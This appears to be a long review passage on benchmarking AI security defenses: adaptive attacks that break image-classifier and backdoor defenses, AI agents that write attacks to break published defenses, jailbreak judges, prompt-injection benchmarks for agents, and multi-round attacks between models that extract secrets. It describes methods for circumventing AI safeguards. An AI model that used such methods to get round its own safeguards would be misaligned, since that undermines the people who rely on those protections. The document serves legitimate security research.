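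Robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the six defenses. Each was tested alone, though the designers of three had suggested combining them with adversarial training, which gives some protection on its own. The seventh defense still had 55% robust accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues did not circumvent both use adversarial training, and had robust accuracies of 47% and 15%.

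Designers could address this by attacking their own defenses properly, and many began to try. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and circumvented all of them.

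The team picked defenses that illustrated different ideas and skipped any it expected to fail for the same reason as another, so its results do not imply a failure rate of 100% among all defenses. But it reported results for every defense it picked, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. The designers agreed that the attacks worked on 12 of the 13 defenses, and the team received no reply about the other.

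Most of the designers had tested their defenses against adaptive attacks, but not well enough. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without reworking it for their own defense. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' and used only well-known tools. The backdoor-defense papers that consider an adaptive attacker may have the same weakness. Reviewers could not fix the problem just by requiring an adaptive attack, because a weak one would meet the requirement.

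### Broken defenses since 2020

Outside researchers have continued to break published defenses. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. They also found 1,652 papers that might propose a defense against adversarial examples, so outsiders have probably never seriously tested most such defenses.

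IEEE S&P, one of the four leading security conferences, published a defense called Sabre in 2024. The same year, Carlini wrote a paper titled "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre", which is listed in Gwern Branwen's *'adversarial examples' directory*. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews other cases. Two teams independently found that diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before passing it to the model, loses its apparent robustness once the attacker calculates the gradient correctly. Another team designed an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

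*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measures how much it helps an attacker to know about the defense. An AI agent that shops online can compress the pictures on a web page before examining them, which removes some adversarial changes. The agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. When the defense was random noise instead, the attacker's knowledge of it lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1%.

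Much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Carlini helped write both of the large re-tests, the 2019 guide that recommends adaptive attacks, and several of the later studies. This overlap is less worrying because anyone who has the altered images can check a reported break by running the defended model on them and counting its mistakes.

### Reading a score as an upper bound

Supporters of leaderboards can accept all this and still find the scores useful. Robust accuracy under a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound on robust accuracy against all attacks, since adding another attack can lower the score but not raise it. For a backdoor defense, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is a lower bound. If it is 5%, the best possible attack succeeds at least 5% of the time.

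A fixed test is therefore a good way to expose weak defenses with little effort. AutoAttack, without being tailored to the defense, revealed most of the exaggeration in the reported score for k-Winners-Take-All, one of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

Upper bounds do not produce a reliable ranking, however. If one defense scores 60% and another 55%, their true figures could be 20% and 50%. RobustBench accepts re-tests by outsiders, which bring the bounds closer to the true figures, but probably more for some defenses than for others. An attacker gets more attention for breaking the leader than for breaking the defense in fortieth place, so a defense may keep an inflated score because nobody has tried to break it. A leaderboard could reduce this unfairness by arranging an adaptive re-test of every defense that reaches the top ten, and by stating beside each score whether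 anyone has attempted such a re-test.

### Tuning a defense to the benchmark

A fixed test can mislead even when nobody designs a new attack, because teams adjust their defenses until the score goes up. In *Adversarial Benchmarking*, a 2026 keynote to a software-testing conference, Böhme explains that once a team checks every possible improvement against the same benchmark, its results are no longer independent. The score can keep rising while performance on new examples stays the same or falls.

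Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a defense on the same 10,000 images, and the true robust accuracy of every version is 60%. Chance typically shifts each score by about half a percentage point. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average, which is twice the gap between first and second place on RobustBench's main list.

In practice, the versions would make many of the same mistakes. If all 100 agreed on 9,000 of the images, only the other 1,000 could affect their ranking, and the winner's score would be about 0.4 points too high. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet models agree with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits the damage from reusing a test.

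Evidence from ordinary image classification is surprisingly reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had used the original test sets heavily for almost a decade. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that every model did substantially worse on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old images still did better.

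On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. If tuning to the old test had produced the gains, the best models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. The general drop in scores may have little to do with tuning. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images, so small differences in how people select photographs can shift every score.

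Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, discusses the common complaint that researchers tune their models to popular tests until the scores become misleading. The argument for benchmarks is that model rankings hold up better than scores. The order of models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet. The order even held on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size.

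Organizers can also keep some of the test data secret. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their public rank repeatedly, but a separate test, used once, decided the winner. The public and final rankings gave little evidence of substantial tuning to the public test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favor of such contests, calls the lack of overfitting on reused tests deeply surprising. The secret test may partly explain it, since entrants knew that tuning to the public one would not win the prize.

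These findings apply to new photographs, but a security test also has to allow for new attacks. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that adversarial robustness does not follow the pattern seen with ordinary new data, because normally trained models have almost no adversarial robustness, however accurate they are. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on variants of that dataset, so the ranking of defenses may stay the same when the images change.

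A defense's high score on a fixed test is less likely to survive a change of attack than a change of photographs, as the fall of Stable Neural ODE on RobustBench shows. A team that keeps whichever design AutoAttack handles badly can also gain much more than the point or so that luck added in the example with 100 versions. Hidden photographs would not reveal the problem, because the gain would show up on them too. Hidden attacks might, if the organizers changed them often enough that designers could not work out what they were.

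### Flaws in a familiar dataset

The more often researchers use a dataset, the less they seem to examine it. In the Dagstuhl report by Biggio and colleagues, Apruzzese faults papers, including the one that introduced AutoAttack, for saying little about the standard datasets they use. He also mentions CICIDS2017, a popular dataset for training intrusion detectors. Its creators described it in 2018, and other researchers documented its flaws in 2021. Papers that used it in between could have inherited the flaws without reviewers noticing.

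Böhme gives a worse example from research on finding software flaws. Models receive a single function, a short piece of a program, and must decide whether it is vulnerable. Their reported results are much better than those of the tools that companies use. Böhme's team took 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets and found that even a security researcher could not judge them without seeing the rest of the program. For most functions labeled safe, the team could invent a program that would make them vulnerable. High scores on such data must therefore come from something other than recognizing vulnerabilities.

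Both examples come from a neighboring field, which uses machine learning for security tasks. Photographs of frogs and trucks are easier to label, so image benchmarks probably contain no flaws this serious. But the software example shows that a whole research community can compete for a long time on a question that has no answer. A leaderboard would increase that risk by giving everyone a reason to use the same data. If the organizers built a second dataset separately and replaced it every few years, researchers would have a chance to notice when a ranking depends on peculiarities of the first.

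### Errors that every user inherits

DEEPSEC, the 2019 testing platform that averaged results over attacks, had more serious faults. Its designers rewrote many well-known attacks and defenses to fit a common interface, so that researchers could compare them easily. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, examined four of the attacks and one defense and found a significant flaw in all five. The attacks were much too weak:

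| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% |

Weak attacks make every defense look better. DEEPSEC also created its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on the same images, so the attacks were not tailored to the defenses. The designers concluded that all the defenses were more or less effective, but according to Carlini, most of them offered no robustness against the best attacks then known.

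The DEEPSEC platform tested adversarial training with PGD unfairly. It used a model that was too small, mixed ordinary images into training that should have used only adversarial ones, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. It then ranked this defense below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

DEEPSEC also made a simple attack called LLC look more effective than its stronger, repeated version, because it tried each attack only on images that had already fooled the undefended model. There were 134 such images for LLC and 1,000 for the repeated version. Against PGD adversarial training, LLC succeeded on about 52 of its images (39%), and the repeated version on 163 (16.3%).

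Teams publishing separate papers make different mistakes, and when their results disagree, readers have reason to be suspicious. A mistake in a shared platform's test affects every result, so it doesn't produce the disagreement that would alert readers. Carlini concludes that "improperly-performed experiments are worse than experiments not performed" if people treat them as authoritative, which is how a reference leaderboard is meant to be treated.

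On the other hand, because the code was all in one place, one outsider could find these faults within months of publication. Finding as many in the code of fifty separate papers would have taken far longer. Most were also avoidable, since the public library CleverHans already had correct versions of all five methods. Leaderboard organizers could wait to use their own version of an attack until its results matched those of an existing version on the same model. They would also have to recalculate old results whenever somebody found an error, or readers would keep citing the wrong numbers.

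### Searching for failures

Böhme thinks better benchmarks alone will not solve these problems. In the same keynote, he argues that researchers collect evidence that their method works when they should look for where it fails. He calls this approach adversarial benchmarking and bases it on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should accept a claim only provisionally, after serious attempts to refute it have failed. Software testers already test programs this way, but he thinks they seldom test their own research as harshly.

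He wants a map of the conditions under which each method does best, rather than a single ranking. His team found, for instance, that LibFuzzer would beat all its rivals on one well-known benchmark for bug-finding tools if the programs in the benchmark were smaller. Such a map would suit backdoor defenses like Metasift, whose results depend so heavily on the dataset that an average would be misleading.

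Authors have little reason to publish their own method's weaknesses if reviewers reward good results. Böhme therefore supports preregistration, in which reviewers judge the idea and the plan before authors run the experiments. He helped set this up at TOSEM, a software-engineering journal, and another journal has adopted it. Preregistration would remove some of the incentive to choose a weak attack, but authors would still need enough skill at attacking to break their own work. The talk is a call to action and includes no trial showing that adversarial benchmarking improves a field's results.

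### Re-testing by AI agents

Böhme also wants researchers to automate attempts to refute a paper's claims. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defenses they examined. At the time, automation meant a fixed program like AutoAttack. An AI agent can now read a defense's code and write a new attack for it.

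AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents do this. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched for diverse image-classifier defenses with public code and found 211 suitable papers. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published methods to make them easy to analyze. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual limits. The defense counts as broken if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

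In the version published at ICML, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates for agents built on two of Anthropic's Claude models and for the best combination of agents:

| Attacker | Course defenses broken | Published code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the course defenses, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the original defenses. A leaderboard that tested attacking agents only on tidy code like that of the course defenses would not have shown this difference, so fixed tests can overrate attackers as well as defenses.

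The defenses that the agents failed to break are not necessarily robust. In the version from March 2025, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this release did not have. Some of the other unbroken defenses may be robust, so even a perfect attacker might not be able to break every defense. A successful attack is not conclusive either, since the team may have run some defenses with poor settings.

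These success rates are also out of date. The newest model in the table is from the first half of 2025, and current agents probably do much better. The clearest evidence from 2026 is for language models, where *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised stronger attacks than more than 30 existing methods. It argues that nobody should believe in a new defense that cannot survive such a search. For image classifiers, Talluri's Auto-ART automates the choice among more than 50 attacks, which is useful, but it does not invent a new attack for each defense.

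In March 2025, an AI agent's attempt to break a defense cost only $0.51 to $3.74, so leaderboard organizers could afford to run one on every entry and repeat it whenever a better model came out. They could check the agent's altered images themselves, so they would not have to trust the agent. Readers could learn little from a failed attempt unless the entry also listed the agent and its budget.

Backdoor defenses would be harder to re-test this way. An agent attacking an image classifier can try thousands of changes to a photograph on the same trained model. To try a new backdoor, the agent usually has to poison the training data, train another model and run the defense on it. The organizers would then have to repeat at least part of that work to check the attack.

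## Why language models and agents are harder to compare

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label. A language model writes text, and an agent may also send an email or change a file, so testers must first decide what counts as a successful attack. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that security problems have therefore become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

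Most of the debate is about two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page, to make the model follow the attacker instead of the user.

Backdoors in language models may be even harder to study. Rando and colleagues compare six research areas against a list of seven difficulties, and only data poisoning and backdoors have all seven. A backdoored language model might spread misinformation, which is much harder to measure than a classifier's wrong label. Language models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage can erase what an attacker planted earlier. Training a clean model for comparison can cost millions of dollars, so testers often have to do without one.

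### Who decides what is harmful

"Harmful" has no formal definition, and developers, countries and individual raters disagree about what counts. Early jailbreak studies searched a model's answer for certain phrases. Most studies now give the answer to a second language model, called a judge, and ask whether the attack worked. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count anything except a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. A defense that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can also get a near-perfect score, because the judge misses the same harmful answers that the filter lets through.

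Judges also disagree with one another. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two popular judges on more than five million answers. The resulting success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human verdicts on 6,642 answers from four open models. Guessing would be right half the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. When the researchers made harmful requests without disguising them, one widely used judge correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them reached the same wrong verdict.

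The sample makes judges look worse than they are on all answers. People labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But flagged answers are what an attack success rate (ASR) consists of, and by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. (The percentages printed beside these counts appear to be the wrong way round.)

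Attacks that try many times benefit most from a judge's mistakes. If a judge flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack that collects 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The Best-of-N attack can send thousands of randomly altered versions of the same request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest attack success rate, but it fell to the lowest when the paper multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful. This correction may be too harsh, since an attack that produces ten flagged answers to a request needs only one of them to be harmful to succeed.

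Even with a perfect judge, some rates would not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the difference between two rates supports conclusions only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. A medical trial would break this rule if it compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A similar problem arises when one jailbreak study reports the success rate of single attempts and another counts a request as broken if any of several attempts works.

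Suppose model A always gives a harmful answer to 20 of 100 requests and never to the other 80, while model B has a 20% chance of giving one on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, ASR is 20% for both models. With ten attempts per request, where one success is enough, ASR stays at 20% for A but rises to 89% for B.

### Attackers without limits

RobustBench limits how much an attacker may change an image. Attacks on language models have no comparable limit, because no input should make a model produce harmful content. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. But asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplied reveals no new weakness, and Rando and colleagues see no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

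Language models accept so many possible inputs that when an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. AttackBench could expose faulty attacks on image classifiers by removing the limit on how much they could change an image. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain that this check does not work for language models, because automatic attacks often fail even without limits or a defense. Automatic attacks have improved since they wrote this in early 2025, as the results in *Claudini* show. Attackers who adapted to each defense have also defeated most of 12 recently published defenses for language models.

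### Settings that papers seldom mention

Small details can change a result even when two teams use the same attack on the same model. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a request, against Llama-3.1-8B. They changed one detail at a time:

| Setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat format, strict filter on the added characters, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
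| Default chat format from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Filter from a popular version of the attack code | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) | 47% |

The test data add more uncertainty. Common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 examples, and some papers use as few as 40, often without explaining how the examples were chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

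Beyer and colleagues describe the same waste that Abad and colleagues see in backdoor research. A team saves money by testing on a small subset it chose itself, but the next team often has to rerun every baseline on its own subset. Many researchers still write their own code even though shared toolboxes exist. In the experience of Beyer and colleagues, researchers find the toolboxes inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn, and maintaining one earns too little academic credit.

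### Many meanings of success for agents

Success should be easier to define for agents, since a program can check whether an email went out, but such checks can be too rigid. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, checks both the user's task and the attacker's goal this way, across 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated settings such as email, banking and travel. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a check that required the mailbox to contain exactly one more message than before. An agent that sent the right email and also a second one would fail the user's task. Correcting such checks and moving some of the injected instructions improved several results by more than 18%.

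Benchmarks for agents also measure very different things. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that carried out attacks and released at least some of their code or data. Seven of the 22 test a defense, and 16 cover only single agents. They also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which are associated with the same studies. Four of them show how little they have in common:

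| Benchmark | What it tests | Size | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in what tools return | 1,054 cases | Direct harm, stolen data |
| AgentHarm | Harmful tasks that take several steps | 110 tasks, 440 with variations | Refusals, completed harmful tasks |
| SafeAgentBench | Dangerous plans for simulated physical tasks | 750 tasks | Task success, rejection, safety |
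| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 1,348 cases | ASR, refusals |

Two studies of agents that work in teams differ on how safe it is to arrange the agents in a chain. In one, the attacker altered messages between agents to change their answers to multiple-choice questions, and chains were particularly vulnerable. In the other, the attacker tried to extract made-up personal details from another agent, and chains were among the safer arrangements. Baek and colleagues explain that the attackers had different powers and aims. A leaderboard with a single column for "attack success" would not show those differences.

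They recommend reporting three outcomes separately: whether the model's answer changed, whether the agent's plan or action changed, and whether the attack caused real damage outside the agent. Their counts cover only the studies they selected, so the field as a whole may test defenses more or less often than those studies do.

### One defense with two false-alarm rates

Defenses for agents are just as hard to compare. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined six published defenses for a common standard that connects language models to outside tools. They concluded that no two published figures were comparable, because each team used its own data, assumptions about the attacker and rule for counting detections. Only three of the six defenses had a usable published false-alarm rate, and one of those rates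 ranged from 2.35% to 29.41%, depending on the language model behind the defense.

They then audited their own defense, CASCADE, on 5,000 texts. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, its false-alarm rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.51% if only blocks did. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the lower one would not know that CASCADE referred 68.5% of all texts to a person.

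The test data also inflated CASCADE's results. About two-thirds of the texts used one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether a text was an attack. Putting the same texts into templates cut false alarms from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised detection from 86% to 98%.

The first version of their preprint, from April 2026, reported one component's results as those of the whole system and ranked it against other defenses. The second version withdrew the ranking because nobody had run the other defenses on the same data. Few teams check their own work this carefully, so other published figures may well have similar problems.

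### One round or fifteen

A single choice in the test protocol can make a model look almost immune to attack or clearly vulnerable. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 invented scenarios. Each of the 945 battles lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker retained its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender had no memory of previous rounds.

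Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. Both sets of figures come from the same transcripts, and the success rate was still rising when the battles ended. The gap between first-round and 15-round rates may be smaller on other tasks, because Jain and colleagues designed the scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds.

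Smaller experiments, on three scenarios each, changed what the two sides could remember:

| What changed | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees earlier attempts and replies | 0 of 36 battles won | 13 of 36 |
| Defender sees earlier rounds | Attacker wins 31 of 54 | Attacker wins 17 of 54 |

Both attackers in the top row had 15 attempts, so the difference between them comes from learning. A benchmark whose defender has no memory would overstate the danger to a service that keeps track of the whole conversation.

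Changing the scoring rule reversed the order of two models. Under the main rule, Opus did slightly better than GPT-5.4, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Under a broader rule that also counted secrets quoted in a refusal, attackers succeeded against Opus in 15.2% of battles and against GPT-5.4 in 10.8%. In some of the extra successes, the model had only repeated text that the attacker supplied.

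An overall ranking also hides that models are weak against different attacks. In a scenario about protecting a previous user's password, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 battles and each of the other two models in 1 of 15. When attackers faked the authority to get a scientific paper accepted, they beat only Gemini, in 8 of 15 battles. Larger follow-up tests confirmed both patterns.

### Models that change without notice

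A researcher can download an open model and keep the same copy for years. A closed model runs on a company's servers, and the company can update it, add a filter or withdraw it without telling anyone. Schwinn and colleagues give an example from 2023, when attacks developed on open models also worked on the largest closed ones. Some of the closed models soon resisted these attacks, but outsiders could not tell whether they had become more robust in general or the companies had only blocked that kind of attack.

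A model update may have affected the tests by Jain and colleagues. With Opus as the attacker in the scientific-paper scenario, Gemini lost 11 of 20 battles in one round of data collection and 47 of 60 in another. Either luck or an update could explain the difference, and the team has no record of which revision of Gemini answered in at least some of the battles.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out closed models because their makers often change or retire them without notice, and because companies frequently suspended the accounts that the team used to submit harmful requests.

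### Harder problems or the wrong goals

Schwinn and colleagues published their paper in the same month as the first version of the paper by Rando and colleagues. The two teams worked independently and agree on a good deal. Both say that researchers have moved on to language models without solving the simpler problem of attacks that make small changes to images. They also complain that closed models make results hard to reproduce, and they want more work on narrow problems with measurable answers.

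The two papers disagree about the main cause. Rando and colleagues emphasize the problems themselves, which have vague goals and unlimited attackers. Schwinn and colleagues put more blame on what researchers try to achieve. They argue that pursuing better benchmark numbers without rigorous tests led to a decade of failed defenses, and that the race to break the newest closed models could do similar damage. This resembles the complaint about publication pressure, but neither paper measures researchers' incentives.

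Schwinn and colleagues also suggest more detailed remedies. One is to limit test sets to a single, easily recognized kind of output, such as slurs. Another is to train a model to hide a key unless it receives a secret input. Anyone can check whether the model revealed the key, so the test needs no judge, and its designers know that a successful attack exists. The paper also asks for community leaderboards, since its criticism of benchmark numbers is about chasing high scores on poor tests rather than about scoring itself.

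Rando and colleagues mainly want researchers to state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or a scientific question. They think showing a real vulnerability can be useful even when nobody can measure the harm precisely. Scientific questions, however, need well-defined problems.

Schwinn and colleagues admit that narrow problems may have little to do with real attacks. Defenses that resist tiny pixel changes can fail when an image's colors change, and people, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense worked on most leading models. Another objection is that the field must be making progress because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that models may have improved against average attacks while remaining vulnerable to the best ones.

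Image generators improved quickly despite flawed metrics, so Beyer and colleagues raise the possibility that bad measurements do little harm. This is not very reassuring for defenses, because people can see when a picture looks better, but they can't tell by looking whether a defense will withstand the next attack.

These critics are a fairly small group. Schwinn also helped write the paper by Beyer and colleagues and is the contact for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on the 2020 re-tests of image defenses, co-wrote Rando's paper. But the audit of CASCADE and the review of agent studies, which come from other teams, describe much the same confusion.

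### What a shared record could still do

A shared record would work best for defenses tested on frozen open models. Jain and colleagues organized a competition in which every team used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, and could change only the instructions and code around it. The attack success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defenses. Since every team used the same model, the teams' own work must account for most of that difference.

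The tasks could also be held constant if each had a version number and the record included everything the agent started with. Baek and colleagues list what to record, including the agent's memory, permissions, tool versions and a log of its actions. The same request can lead to different actions if the memory, permissions or tools change. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test requests regularly, perhaps every quarter, so that developers cannot train their models on the whole test.

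A fixed list of successful attacks would be much less useful. When Jain and colleagues replayed the attacks from 62 successful battles, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but only 12% against the other two. A new model could therefore look safe because the saved attacks were made for another one. The record would also need to include the attacking program, with a stated number of attempts.

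As with models, organizers would need to publish each judge's exact version, instructions and threshold for success. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and having people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defense. Organizers should also save the models' answers, privately if they are dangerous, so that a better judge could re-score old results without anyone repeating the attacks.

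Every result would need a date and the version of the scoring rules used. Jain and colleagues reported success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for the 945 battles in their ICML abstract. The rates in their July 2026 version are 7.9% to 16.8%, probably because they had revised the scoring. Without the date and scoring version, someone could mistake the drop for an improvement in the models.

A dated result on a closed model is useful as history but unreliable as a baseline for later comparisons. Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period. Without this access, researchers would have to test a new defense and its rivals on the closed model at about the same time, even if results for the rivals were already on record.

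## What repeated experiments and a shared record cost

Re-running rival defenses uses a lot of computing even when the models are open and the test images stay the same. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of processor time for 2,798 successful runs, or about an hour and a half per run. Failed runs took additional time, up to a limit of ten hours each. The reported experiments used about 78% of the team's supercomputer credits, and preparation, errors and adjustments used the rest.

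A team that could cite verified baseline results would avoid most of this work. How much the field would save depends on how many papers could use the same results and how often those results needed updating.

### Runs saved and runs added

Suppose $N$ papers a year each propose one defense and compare it with $b$ baselines in $c$ settings. A setting is one combination of dataset, model, attack and poisoning rate. If every team re-runs its baselines, the field does $N(b+1)c$ runs a year. This falls to $Nc$ if teams test only their own defenses and cite a trusted record for the others. With 50 papers, five baselines and 100 settings, the field does 30,000 runs a year without a record and 5,000 with one.

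Fifty papers and five baselines are close to the real figures for backdoor defenses at the nine conferences that Abad and colleagues searched. A hundred settings is more than most papers use. Three datasets, two models, four attacks and one poisoning rate make only 24 settings, which reduces the number of runs saved from 25,000 a year to 6,000.

The record's organizers would also have to check what authors submit. Repeating one result in ten would add 500 runs to the 5,000, and repeating all of them would add 5,000.

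New attacks become more expensive as the record grows, because the organizers have to run each one against the defenses already stored. If the 100 settings consist of five attacks with 20 settings each, a new attack needs 20 runs per stored defense. With $D$ stored defenses and $V$ checking runs a year, the saving disappears when the number of new attacks per year reaches

$$a = \frac{Nbc - V}{20D}.$$

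| Defenses in the record | Runs to add one attack | New attacks a year that cancel the saving, without checks | The same, with every new result checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 20 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 5 | 4 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2 |

At 50 new defenses a year, the record would hold 250 after five years and 500 after ten. The table's figures are based on the organizers retiring an old attack whenever they add one. If they kept every attack and added two a year, after five years authors would have to test each new defense in 300 settings instead of 100.

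However, the organizers can avoid re-running everything. Testing only the 20 leading defenses against a new attack would take 400 runs, no matter how large the record became. They could also run each combination only when a paper first needed the result, then store that result. Apart from the checks, a record built this way could never use more computing than separate papers do, but its rankings would have gaps.

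A mismatch between the record's tests and those in papers would reduce the saving more. BackdoorBench's tests match less than 5% of the runs by Abad and colleagues. If a record covered only 5% of the baseline runs that authors needed, it would save 1,250 runs a year, but testing one new attack against 50 stored defenses would take 1,000. The saving therefore depends mainly on whether researchers agree on a common set of tests. Teams that now copy old figures would save no computing, but their comparisons would become more reliable.

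### Electricity and carbon

Abad and colleagues argue that reference leaderboards would promote "environmentally responsible practices", but they give no figure for energy or carbon. McGinness and Pagendam (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, used software to search all 5,285 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found almost no reporting of environmental impact.

If one graphics processor (GPU) draws 300 watts, 170 days of computing take about 1,200 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Cooling and other overheads might raise that to 1,900 kWh. At $0.12 per kWh, the electricity would cost about $230. At 566 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, the emissions would be about 1.1 tonnes, roughly what an average gasoline car emits over 4,400 kilometers. The overhead, price and carbon figures are American or global averages from *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and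 colleagues, 2023), so the figures for a Dutch supercomputer will differ.

On the same assumptions, avoiding the 25,000 runs in the example would save the entire research field about 17,000 kWh a year, which amounts to $2,100 of electricity and ten tonnes of carbon dioxide. This saving is small, and it would be smaller still if researchers used the freed computing time for other experiments.

Measured figures are scarce. *Towards Sustainable SecureML* (Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj, 2024) describes itself as the first study of the carbon footprint of this kind of research. Its experiments attacked small MNIST classifiers on a CPU without a GPU. At one attack strength, an ordinary model used about 0.8 watt-hours and a model trained to resist attacks used about 1.1. The second figure is the sum of processor and memory energy, because the paper's printed total leaves out the processor. The timings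 are also doubtful. A one-step attack should take equally long however much it is allowed to change the image, but the reported times rise with each increase in that limit, by 16 or 17 seconds for the ordinary model and 23 to 26 for the robust one. The software may have been recording a running total. These results are too small and too uncertain to apply to a whole field.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models to resist adversarial examples, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours, and sampled the GPUs' power draw. Among the best models at each level of compute, robust accuracy scaled as compute to the power 0.01, while emissions scaled as compute to the power 0.95. Ten times as much compute would therefore raise a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4% and multiply emissions by about nine. The fit covers one small dataset, and models trained with extra synthetic images improved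 faster.

This finding complicates the environmental case for leaderboards. Training one of the largest models took more than 16 days on four GPUs, or over 1,500 GPU-hours, which is more than a third of the time that Abad and colleagues spent on all their successful runs. A ranking by robust accuracy alone gives teams a reason to train such models. If it led to even a few more of these runs a year, they could cancel much of the energy saved on baselines. Listing the computing used for each entry would at least let readers see when a team had reached its rank by using more of it.

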